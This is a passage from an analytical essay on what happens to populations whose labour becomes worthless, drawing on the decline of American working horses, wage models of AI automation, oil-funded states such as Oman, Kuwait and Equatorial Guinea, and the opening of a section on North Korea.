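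Other kinds of forced labour would be harder to automate away. In 2024, the ILO estimated that forced labour generates 236 billion dollars a year in illegal profits, nearly three-quarters of it from commercial sexual exploitation. Those customers are paying for access to a human being, and some may not accept a machine instead. Governments force people to work as a punishment as well as for what they produce. A state that imprisons its opponents has reasons to keep them imprisoned even if their labour is worth nothing.

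## Working horses after the engine

An owner of farm horses, much like an owner of forced workers, compared what each animal produced with what it cost to feed and look after. The cotton gin had replaced one task and increased the demand for labour in the others, but the petrol engine eventually took over almost everything that working horses did. Horses therefore come closer than any human population to the complete redundancy that the four-premise argument describes. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat the decline of working horses as a warning about human labour.

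### From 27 million to 3 million

Nineteenth-century railways took over long journeys, but horses still pulled ploughs and carried goods and passengers to the stations. The number of horses kept growing until cars, lorries and tractors could do the short journeys and field work too.

The date of the peak depends on which animals one counts. In the mid-1920s, *Time* magazine reported that the United States had 23.0 million horses in 1910 and 21.5 million in 1920. Mules were still becoming more common on farms then. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of the American tractor, put the peak for farm horses and mules together at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 about 3 million remained, a fall of almost 90 per cent in 42 years. The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of tractor power with the animal counts from Kilby (2007), *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine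 Population*.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

In towns and mines, the number of horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925. Farmers replaced theirs much more slowly because early tractors could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. The first tractor that could do both went on sale in 1924. Even in 1940, about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor also had horses or mules.

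### Breeding and slaughter

Horses needed daily care and a lot of land. According to Olmstead and Rhode, a mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, and around 1915 horses and mules consumed the output of 93 million acres, more than a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. They also needed pasture. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres of crops, and farmers had turned most of the old horse pasture over to cattle. Getting rid of the horses freed valuable land, as removing the Native nations had.

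A horse population can shrink long before the horses stop being worth their upkeep. Suppose a mature horse does work worth 100 dollars a year and costs 80 dollars to feed and look after. Its owner gains 20 dollars a year by keeping it, or 200 dollars over ten working years. If raising a foal to working age costs 250 dollars, breeding one loses money. Owners will therefore keep their adult horses but not breed replacements.

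American breeders behaved in roughly this way. The real price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Olmstead and Rhode divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one, and found that a lasting 10 per cent drop in this ratio reduced the number of foals per adult horse by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. According to a 1920s press report, *Decline of Horses*, about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. The average age of the country's horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935.

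The federal Department of Agriculture calculated around 1930 that farmers needed 1.3 million foals a year to maintain the horse population and were producing half that number, a shortfall of about 650,000 a year. By Kilby's count, the population fell by an average of about 640,000 a year between 1925 and 1930. Reduced breeding can therefore account for nearly all of the decline in those years, assuming that horses died at the usual rate.

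Slaughter became more important later. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, compared the number of animals slaughtered for pet food and other animal feed with the yearly drop in the number on farms. Slaughter equalled 6 per cent of the drop in 1940 and 49 per cent in 1956. From 1940 to 1958, Csorba's figures total about 3.4 million animals slaughtered, while the farm population fell by 11.4 million. The slaughter figures cover only federally inspected plants, so the real number was higher. Slaughter for pet food began well before 1940. An article republished by the American Wild Horse Campaign describes a dealer who began canning surplus range horses as dog food after the First World War.

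No one can divide the decline exactly between slaughter and reduced breeding, partly because the two worked together. A farmer who sold an old horse to a dog-food plant shortened its life by perhaps a few years, but the population fell permanently because he did not replace it. This resembles Kaczynski's humane elite, which lets the masses die out by lowering the birth rate, more than his ruthless one. In the ruler's comparison, removing a population this way requires almost nothing of a ruler who already controls its breeding and is willing to wait.

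### What comparative advantage guarantees

An owner has to feed a horse for as long as he wants it to work, but an employer only has to pay a free worker the going wage, and the worker has to live on it. The equivalent danger for people is that machines push the wage below the cost of food and shelter.

A common reply is that people will always have something worth trading, even if machines are better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. A person has a comparative advantage in producing something if she gives up less of other things to produce it than the machines would.

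Suppose a machine can produce 100 rations of food or 100 shirts in a day, and a woman can produce 4 rations or 8 shirts. The machine is far better at both. But in the time it takes to make a shirt, the machine could produce one ration, while she could produce only half a ration in the time she takes to make one. If machines make most of the goods, a shirt will sell for about one ration. She can sew 8 shirts and exchange them for 8 rations, twice what she could have grown. She needs 3 rations a day, so she lives well.

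Now suppose engineers improve the machine so that it makes 1,000 shirts a day, but no more food than before. A shirt is now worth a tenth of a ration, so a day's sewing earns her only 0.8 rations. Her comparative advantage has switched to food, so she goes back to growing 4 rations a day. She is no worse off than she would have been without trade, and she can still feed herself.

That last step depends on her having land. If she rents her plot, and machine owners will pay 2 rations a day for it, she has to match their offer, which leaves her with 2 rations, less than she needs. She still has a comparative advantage in growing food, and no other work would pay her better, but she starves. If she owns the plot, she keeps all 4 rations, and if machine owners raise their offer to 10, she can rent the land to them and stop working.

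Horses had a comparative advantage too. In 1956 farmers still used them on about 12 per cent of the land they sowed with corn and cotton planters, mostly on small farms where a tractor was not worth buying. But Csorba reported that about two-thirds of the farms that worked their horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. There was still work for horses and mules, but not enough to justify keeping 26 million of them.

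### Models of wages under automation

Automation usually raises wages for a time, because each worker produces more with better machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) tried to work out when this would stop. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can. They divided all work into small tasks and ranked them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. As technology improves, machines can do more of the tasks, but producing anything still requires all of them, so the tasks that are hardest to get done limit how much can be produced.

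A simple case of their model shows how wages can collapse before automation is complete. Suppose there are three units of machinery for each worker, and one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker could. When machines can do half the tasks, each automated task has three times as many machines as each remaining task has workers. Labour is the bottleneck, so wages are high. When machines can do three-quarters of the tasks, the same machinery is spread over more tasks and the same workers over fewer, so each automated task has as many machines as each remaining task has workers. If automation goes further, some workers have to compete directly with machines, and the wage falls to what a machine doing the same work would earn. This can happen while almost a quarter of the tasks still need people, because there are more workers than those tasks can employ at a higher wage.

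More machinery postpones the collapse. With nine units of machinery per worker, it happens only when machines can do 90 per cent of the tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore described wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If machines can eventually do every task, workers lose the race however much capital there is. If enough tasks always remain out of reach, wages may rise forever.

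In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow about as fast as they did in rich countries over the past century when a constant share of the remaining tasks is automated each year. When full automation arrives within 20 years, or within five, output grows far faster but wages collapse. In another run, wages collapse after a burst of automation, then recover as capital catches up. Korinek and Suh also found that shortages of things nobody can manufacture, such as minerals, make the outlook for wages worse. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even when machines could do those jobs.

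The threshold depends on assumptions that are hard to check, especially how many difficult tasks there are. Past experience does not settle the matter either. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argued that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it created them in the past because people were the bottleneck.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, put numbers on the danger. He guessed that there was about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and about two in three within 100 years. His argument begins with a standard formula for total output,

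*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*,

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. An AI system that can do any job counts as extra labour. The wage is what one more worker would add to output, so it falls as labour becomes more plentiful unless capital or technology makes up for it.

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with land accounting for the rest, wages fall by 60 per cent when AI increases the supply of labour tenfold and nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21 per cent. They still fall because the amount of land is fixed, and technology has to improve by about 26 per cent to prevent this. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages halve unless technology improves, and it has to double to prevent any fall.

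Barnett thought faster innovation might well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrived. He did not expect this to last, because physics limits how productive technology can become. Even growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once innovation slowed, more AI workers would keep pushing wages down, while land and energy remained scarce.

In past farming societies, hunger set a floor under wages. If people earned too little to live on, some died, labour became scarcer and wages rose again. AI workers would remove that floor, since they could keep multiplying as long as their work covered the cost of running them, which could be far below the cost of feeding a person.

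The case for an eventual fall is stronger than the case for a fall within 20 years. Physical limits may be thousands of years away, so a collapse by 2045 would need a different cause, such as AI multiplying much faster than the factories, roads and other capital it works with. But AI might also help to build that capital faster. The probabilities are Barnett's judgement and are not derived from the formula.

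### Automation in 2026

Wages in these models depend partly on the cost of having a machine do the same work, which is falling quickly. Epoch AI, in *Economic impact of AI* (2026), estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If a system that could replace a particular office worker cost 50,000 dollars a year to run, at that rate its annual cost would fall below 4,000 dollars within a year. However, the estimate is based on tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and most jobs involve much more than that.

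The research group also estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of the most advanced AI systems at once. The upper figure is about the size of the American labour force. These are estimates of capacity, not of how many jobs AI has replaced. In October 2026 employers still relied on people for most work, and most working-age adults in rich countries still had jobs.

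Total employment may be a late indicator of how far machines have replaced workers. By the mid-1920s horses accounted for only 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power that farmers were acquiring, but they still supplied most of the power already on farms, so the number of horses at work understated the change. If employers start to replace people in the same way, recruitment and training will probably fall before total employment does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warned that firms and workers may stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which would speed up the replacement.

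### How people differ from horses

Unlike horses, people can own property, which can support them when their wages fall. The tenant and the owner in the shirt example do the same work and have the same skills, but only the owner survives a rise in rents. The household in Korinek and Suh's basic model owns all the capital and supplies the labour, so it can lose its wage and still grow richer. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expected full automation to leave most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people would also have income from investments and other sources. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the distinction between wages and income is sound.

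How people would fare if machines replaced their labour depends on what they own. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour. If that share fell to zero, a worker with no savings would lose nearly all her income unless somebody gave her part of the new wealth. They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. If the economy grew tenfold and people's share of it fell to a fifth of its former level, they would have twice as much as before but far less influence. If demand from machines also raised the price of land and energy, people without property might not be able to afford food.

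Property protects its owners only while someone enforces their rights, as the Cherokee learned when they lost their farms. People can also vote for governments that will protect their property or share the proceeds of automation, but their votes may count for less once the state no longer needs their work. Strikes also lose much of their force if employers can replace the strikers with machines.

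Unlike horses, people can also fight back. Farmers had no reason to fear a revolt by unwanted horses, and a slaughterhouse would pay for the carcasses. People would resist being killed, so they are less likely to share the horses' fate, but a ruler who fears them may keep them under guard even if their work is worth nothing.

Owners also decided how many foals were born, whereas people mostly decide for themselves whether to have children, so a fall in wages would not reduce the human population as directly. It could still do so if people could not afford children, or if a government discouraged people from having them.

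### Why some horses survived

The number of horses and mules fell to about 3 million around 1960 and has since recovered. Of several estimates for the early 2000s, Kilby considered the most complete to be an industry survey that counted 9.2 million horses in 2003. People now keep most horses as companions or for recreation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, discuss this recovery in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website for their book. They say the remaining horses survive because people like them, and argue that even fewer real ones would be left if someone invented artificial horses that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate. People would therefore have to remain useful to a powerful AI or hope that it cared about them. Whether it would care is a separate question about how people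 build it.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the decline as a "massive upsurge in death", which exaggerates the role of killing, since much of the decline came from reduced breeding. But they are right that usefulness cannot explain why people keep most of today's horses. Csorba found that even on farms in 1956, 15 per cent of horses and mules did no work or were only for riding. Their owners presumably kept them out of fondness or because a little pasture cost almost nothing.

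This kind of support can be withdrawn when it becomes expensive. The federal government protects wild horses on public land, removes those that exceed the land's capacity and offers them for adoption. In 2005 it spent about 20 million dollars, or roughly 750 dollars per animal, on keeping captured horses and donkeys. Until December 2004 it had to provide lifelong care for the animals nobody would adopt. To save that cost, Congress then allowed their unrestricted sale and removed the conditions meant to keep buyers from sending them to slaughter.

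## Oil states, where rulers need little from their people

No government has yet ruled a population whose labor was made worthless by machines. The closest existing cases are states that get most of their revenue from oil. A few thousand workers, many of them foreigners, can run oilfields that pay for an entire government, so a ruler can grow rich while most citizens produce nothing he needs. Citizens of these states have fared very differently from one country to the next, and political scientists have identified some of the reasons.

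A *rentier state* is a country where foreigners pay large rents directly to the government and only a few people take part in earning them. A rent is income well above the cost of production. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) explains that oil fits this definition and most crops do not, because farming employs many people and the export earnings usually go to private sellers. Fuel exports in 1995 were worth 46 per cent of national output in Kuwait, 38 per cent in Oman and 13 per cent in Norway.

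### How oil money changes a ruler's choices

A government with enough oil can tax its citizens lightly or not at all. Many historians trace the parliaments of England and France to bargaining over taxes, in which kings needed money and their subjects demanded a say in return. A ruler with enough oil income doesn't need to bargain this way. Ross cited research showing that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. He also quoted a sceptic, John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, although heavy taxes had caused revolts.

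Low taxes also give a ruler less reason to educate people. Suppose 5 million people earn 2,000 dollars a year each, and better schools would raise their incomes by 10 per cent, or 1 billion dollars in total, at a yearly cost of 150 million. A government that takes a fifth of all incomes in tax would gain 200 million. If oil has allowed it to cut the tax rate to 2 per cent, it would gain only 20 million and lose money on the schools, even though the people would benefit just as much.

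A ruler can also use oil revenue to stay in power, by giving government jobs and contracts to people who might otherwise oppose him and by hiring more police and soldiers. Ross added a slower effect. Growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes, such as wider education, that tend to produce democratic government.

None of this settles how a ruler will treat people he doesn't need. In the ruler's comparison, their output (*y*) is close to zero, but he can easily afford to support or guard them, and he can also ignore them. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, found that political scientists disagreed about what he would do. Some expected oil-rich rulers to keep their people quiet with generous welfare. Others expected a small elite to take the money and leave everyone else in misery.

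### Generosity and neglect

Some rulers of oil states have provided for their people far better than others. Eibl and Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. If Equatorial Guinea had matched Oman's proportional improvement, its 2010 figure would have been about 15.

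The comparison is a little unfair, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea's large fields opened only in the mid-1990s. But by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had received large oil revenues for more than a decade, and its child death rate was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

Eibl and Hertog argued that oil-rich rulers should normally be expected to neglect their people, because they gain little from a healthy and educated population, and educated people are better able to challenge them. These rulers turn to welfare when an organised movement with mass support tries to take over the central government, using it to draw supporters away from the rebels. Rulers without oil may face the same threat, but they often have to choose between soldiers and clinics, whereas oil-rich rulers can pay for both.

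Oman is Eibl and Hertog's main example. In the 1960s, rebels in the southern region of Dhofar took up arms, and their leaders later adopted a Marxist programme of overthrowing the Gulf monarchies. Sultan Qaboos deposed his father in 1970, when Oman had only three modern schools. He fought the rebels with British and Iranian help and rapidly built schools, roads and clinics. Eibl and Hertog expected separatist revolts to have no such effect on welfare, because people who want their own state will not necessarily give up that aim in return for better hospitals.

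They tested this across many countries by comparing each threatened state with a weighted average of unthreatened states with similar earlier records. In oil-rich countries where rebels sought control of the central government, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than it would otherwise have been. Inequality in health care and education also fell, though the results for primary schools were mixed. They did not find the same benefit from separatist revolts, or in countries without oil. Rebellions do not break out at random, so some other feature of these countries could explain part of the result, but that feature would also have to explain why the benefit appeared only in oil-rich countries where rebels sought central power.

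Equatorial Guinea also had an earlier ruler who still needed labour. Francisco Macías Nguema, the first president after independence in 1968, killed tens of thousands of people by most estimates, and perhaps a third of the population fled. Cocoa was then the main export. When Nigeria brought home the migrants who worked on the plantations, Macías ordered citizens to replace them, and soldiers rounded up some 20,000 people. His nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him in 1979, and the country later developed an oil industry that needed few local workers. Obiang's government has jailed and tortured opponents but mostly ignored the rest of the population. The contrast between the two rulers roughly fits the first of the four premises, although Macías killed far more people than any need for cocoa workers could explain.

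The table adds two countries that people often hold up as successes. The figures are approximate and describe 2023.

| | Norway | Kuwait | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue from oil and gas | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| Output per person | $87,000 | $33,000 | $7,000 |
| Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | 2 | 9 | 70 |
| Freedom House score for political and civil liberty (out of 100) | 98 | 38 | 5 |
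| Government | Parliamentary democracy | Monarchy; the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024 | President in power since a coup in 1979 |

Norway offers limited encouragement because its government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, including heavy taxes on income and spending, so it still needs productive citizens. Kuwait is a better test, because its government could pay most of its bills even if no Kuwaiti worked. It charges no income tax, provides free schooling and health care, and employs about four in five working citizens. Kuwaitis have lived this way since the 1950s, much more comfortably than most of humanity but without full control of their government. Their situation is somewhere between broad benefit and dystopia, so it doesn't fit the two-way split well.

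### The workers whom Gulf rulers do need

Kuwaiti and Qatari citizens can live this way partly because foreigners fill most private-sector jobs. Foreigners make up about nine in ten residents of Qatar and about two-thirds of those in Kuwait. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer. Someone who leaves a bad job may become an illegal resident, which gives the employer a great deal of power even without physical confinement. In 2020, Qatar stopped requiring migrants to get their employer's permission to change jobs, and soon afterwards it set a minimum wage of about 275 dollars a month. Human rights groups have continued to report unpaid wages and confiscated passports.

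Gulf governments thus support citizens whose work they hardly need, while letting employers coerce foreigners whose work they need badly. This fits the claim that rulers oppress people for their labour, but it also fits the simpler explanation that rulers look after only members of their own nation. Both explanations are probably partly true, since the same governments pay highly skilled foreigners well.

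When a Gulf employer no longer needs a migrant, the government normally sends the migrant home. This is easy because another country will take the person in, but a ruler of the whole world would have no other country to send people to. Useful people can be expelled too. Several hundred thousand Palestinians lived in Kuwait in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and officials. Their leaders sided with Iraq when it invaded Kuwait that year, and after the war Kuwait drove out most of the Palestinians who remained.

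Citizenship can be insecure. Starting in 2024, the Kuwaiti government revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage. The government said it was correcting fraud and error. But when citizens share oil income, each person who loses citizenship also leaves more for the others, much as in the oil example from Esteban and colleagues' work on mass killing.

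### Does oil prevent democracy?

If oil makes rulers less dependent on their people, oil states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil. Ross tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, using regression to hold differences such as income and the size of the Muslim population constant. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and this was also true outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

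This method can mislead if countries differ in ways that nobody has measured. Suppose a country has had corrupt courts for centuries. Investors avoid it, so it develops little besides oil, and its rulers use the same courts to crush opponents. The country will then rely heavily on oil and be a dictatorship, even if oil did nothing to cause the dictatorship.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. A permanent feature such as an old legal tradition cannot explain why a country changed. They used records from 1800 to 2006 and looked closely at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Greater resource wealth appeared to go with less democracy in only eight of these countries and with more democracy in 19, and they saw no clear pattern in the other 26. Their wider statistical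 tests also showed no sign that resource wealth made countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that most of it came from a time when oil could not have had this effect. No country produced much oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits. Governments in the developing world took control of the industry mainly in the 1970s. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

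They also pointed out that comparing a country only with its own past doesn't show what would have happened without oil. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world moved much further in that direction, so oil may have slowed their progress.

The reply is convincing about the years before 1970, when most of these governments had little oil revenue to spend, but less so about the size of the effect since then. On one of Andersen and Ross's estimates, a large rise in a country's oil income lowers its democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They calculated that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy within the oil-producing countries after 1984.

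*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries in which oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. Scores had been flat relative to the trend in the decade before the peak, which makes it less likely that these countries were already becoming more democratic. Even so, they remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

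Scholars still disagree about whether oil wealth hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no reliable long-run effect of oil income on any of several measures of democracy. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) found no consensus on whether the curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Ross (2015) likewise concluded from a review of the field that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, and that it increases corruption. Oil may therefore do more to keep dictatorships in power than to create them.

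Durability matters most for long-term dystopia. *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2024) estimated that a giant oil or gas discovery reduces an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 per cent. Suppose an autocrat has a 6 per cent chance of falling each year and oil cuts it to 3.6 per cent. He then has an even chance of staying in power for about 19 years instead of 11. The chance of the same arrangement lasting a century rises from about 0.2 per cent to 2.6 per cent, and the chance of it lasting 500 years is negligible either way. A dynasty can outlast many rulers. The Al Sabah family has led Kuwait since the eighteenth century, but nobody has yet seen how such a family would fare after the oil money ran out.

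### From oil to artificial intelligence

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argued that AI able to replace human workers would give governments and companies the incentives of an oil state. Like an oilfield, such AI would need enormous investment and would enrich the few who controlled it. They thought that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in charge by voting or rebelling. Once AI brought in the money, governments would gain little from funding schools, and companies would gain nothing from paying wages.

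One proposed way to tell whether AI is making governments less dependent on taxing their citizens is to track the share of revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies grew towards the levels of oil revenue in those two countries, governments would need less from their citizens. The measure is useful but incomplete, since a government can rely on a few companies for revenue and still have to answer to voters.

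Drago and Laine expected the AI version of the curse to be worse than the original. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to prepare their people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them too. A common objection is that people will always prefer humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine replied that this preference creates jobs only if someone pays for them, and that parents without wages could not pay and governments would have little reason to fund the schools.

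*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone sets out to neglect people. Companies and governments that replace people with AI would outcompete those that don't, and human influence would shrink. The essay gives particular attention to security forces. Automating them would remove two restraints on governments: the need to treat soldiers' families tolerably, and the risk that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

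Kulveit and colleagues also saw a danger in the obvious remedy of taxing AI to give everyone an income. People would depend on the government for food while it depended on them for nothing, so they would have little leverage if it later cut the payments. Even terrible regimes in the past needed people to run them and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, but an automated state might not need people and might survive that failure. They thought extinction could follow if people lost control of the land and energy they need to live. This is another way redundancy could lead to extinction, and it doesn't require anyone to decide to kill people.

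The analogy with oil is imperfect. Oil states sell to foreign customers, most of whom earn their money by working. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it is not obvious who would buy what the machines made. Drago and Laine answered that the owners would have projects of their own, such as settling Mars or defending their position, and that companies could trade land, energy and computers with one another. Such an economy would be strange but possible. Medieval lords also spent much of their income on castles and wars that did little for the peasants.

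A more hopeful objection is that a democracy can survive oil wealth, as Norway's has. Drago and Laine cited a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Several of the countries leading in AI are established democracies and might do the same. Drago and Laine thought this would be difficult. They quoted the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who warned that his country had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press before it found oil. Even Norway, which now has a public investment fund worth more than 300,000 dollars per citizen, gets most of its government revenue from outside the oil industry, and no large democracy has yet relied almost entirely on rents.

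Oman suggests that even a dictator may share his wealth if he fears a revolt. Drago and Laine gave three reasons not to count on this. The ruler would still prefer to spend the money elsewhere, he could return to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones might leave him with no revolt to fear. The third reason is the most serious. Eibl and Hertog partly answer the second. Drawing on earlier research, they expected welfare programmes to last once rulers had created them, partly because cutting them could give opponents a cause to organise around, though that protection also depends on opponents being able to organise.

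*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, rejects the idea that only two outcomes are likely. It considers a dictator whose regime never falls. The society under him could be excellent, terrible or anything in between, depending on what he wanted. If that is right, the outcome depends heavily on whether very rich rulers would want to help people who had nothing to offer them.

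### How cheap generosity could become

The hopeful half of the two-way split depends on support costing a rich ruler almost nothing. World output is about 200 trillion dollars a year, adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, and the world has about 8.2 billion people. The table shows the cost of giving each of them an income, assuming nobody earns anything else.

| Income per person per day | Yearly cost (trillions) | Share of world output today | Share of an economy 100 times larger |
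|---|---|---|---|
| $3 (about the World Bank's line for extreme poverty) | $9 | 4.5% | 0.045% |
| $10 | $30 | 15% | 0.15% |
| $30 (a modest living in a rich country) | $90 | 45% | 0.45% |
| $100 | $299 | 150% | 1.5% |

Giving everyone on Earth 30 dollars a day would take nearly half of today's world output, which no government could raise without enormous disruption. In an economy 100 times larger, it would take less than half of 1 per cent. The governments of the main donor countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of national income in foreign aid in 2024, mostly to people who contributed little to the donors' economies. The same fraction of the larger economy would give everyone about 22 dollars a day.

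These figures assume that the population and the price of necessities stay the same. With ten times as many people, the cost would be ten times as high. If machines competed for land and energy and made a decent life 20 times as expensive, the 30-dollar standard would take 9 per cent of output. Even without these changes, it would take 15 per cent if people lost their wages when the economy was only three times its present size. The early years of redundancy could therefore be more dangerous than the later ones.

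Economists have a more general argument for expecting generosity from the very rich, which *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses and then criticises. It assumes that a person's satisfaction has two parts:

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where *x* is what the person spends on personal pleasures and *y*, in this formula, is what the person spends on moral aims. Each extra dollar of personal spending matters less than the one before, because there are only so many houses one can enjoy. Each extra dollar of moral spending matters about as much as the one before, because there is always someone else to help. Economists call this pattern *quasilinear utility*.

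Suppose a ruler gets the same pleasure from each doubling of his personal spending, and cares so little about others that he prefers luxuries until he has spent a billion dollars on them. He gives away nothing if he has 500 million dollars, half if he has 2 billion, and 99 per cent if he has 100 billion. A ruler who is a hundred times more selfish spends 100 billion on himself before giving away the rest. If wealth grows enough, a ruler with almost any concern for others will eventually give away most of his money.

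The two-way split needs much less generosity than this. Suppose the ruler's interest in helping people fades as quickly as his interest in luxuries, so he always gives away 1 per cent of what he has. If he owned an economy 100 times larger than today's, that 1 per cent would pay for the 30-dollar income twice over.

Equatorial Guinea is a reason not to rely on even that much. Basic health care in a poor country costs very roughly 100 dollars per person a year, which is little more than 1 per cent of the 8,000 dollars per person that the country earned from its resources. Obiang's government could have saved thousands of children without giving up anything it would have noticed. A shortage of doctors and nurses was a real obstacle, but Oman started with the same problem. Foreign aid does not support the theory well either. Donor countries gave about half of 1 per cent of their income in the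 early 1960s, and they now give a smaller share, although their people have become roughly three times richer.

Some selfish wants also grow with wealth. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the examples of wanting to live as long as possible and wanting to collect cosmic resources as other people collect stamps. Rivalry has a similar effect. A person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop after winning, but if many people want it, none of them can stop without risking being overtaken. A ruler who is almost level with a rival may see even half of 1 per cent as essential, though it would be trivial without competitors.

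Drago and Laine raised the same worry about governments, arguing that a state which taxed AI to support its people could fall behind those that did not. This is plausible at the early stage, but later the handicap would be slight. Suppose one state grows by 10 per cent a year, while another loses 0.45 per cent of that growth by supporting its citizens and so grows by 9.955 per cent. After a century the second state would be only about 4 per cent poorer.

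Spending on moral aims may not help anyone. Rulers have often cared intensely about things besides human welfare, and *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the hypothetical example of one who uses his fortune to build endless temples to his favourite god. Such a ruler never has enough, and he may want the land people live on. His beliefs might also require him to punish them. Wealth makes cruelty cheap, just as it does kindness, because guarding and feeding an oppressed population would cost only a tiny part of a much larger economy. Even a mild taste for domination could then outweigh the expense. The falling cost of supporting people is therefore a reason to expect support only if rulers who want to help are more common than rulers who want to dominate or punish.

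Growth also does little to reduce the threat that free people pose (*f* in the ruler's comparison). The emir of Kuwait could afford to keep his subjects comfortable and still chose to suspend their parliament. A frightened ruler may doubt that modest gifts will make him safer. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. The rulers Eibl and Hertog described had reason to neglect their people, because they feared educated citizens, but also to provide for them, because they feared rebellious ones. A ruler with automated police might have little to fear from either, and his subjects' welfare would then depend mainly on whether he cared about them.

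## North Korea and the prospect of permanent rule

Unlike rulers with oil money, the Kim family has never had much with which to buy off the people it fears. It has ruled North Korea since the state was founded in 1948, and most of its subjects are poor, often hungry, and unable to travel, trade or speak freely. The regime has survived the loss of its main foreign patron, a famine and the deaths of two rulers. No modern state comes closer to a long-term dystopia, so North Korea is a good case for studying what such a regime wants from its people and what could make one permanent.

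### How the Kims have kept power

In the 1990s, many experts expected the North Korean regime to fall. Soviet aid had ended, and a famine in 1996–97 killed perhaps a million people. The general commanding American forces in South Korea said in 1997 that the North would "disintegrate", and a team of American officials and outside experts predicted it would collapse within five years. In *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, Byman and Lind (2010) argued that the Kims had stayed in power by using methods common among dictators worldwide.

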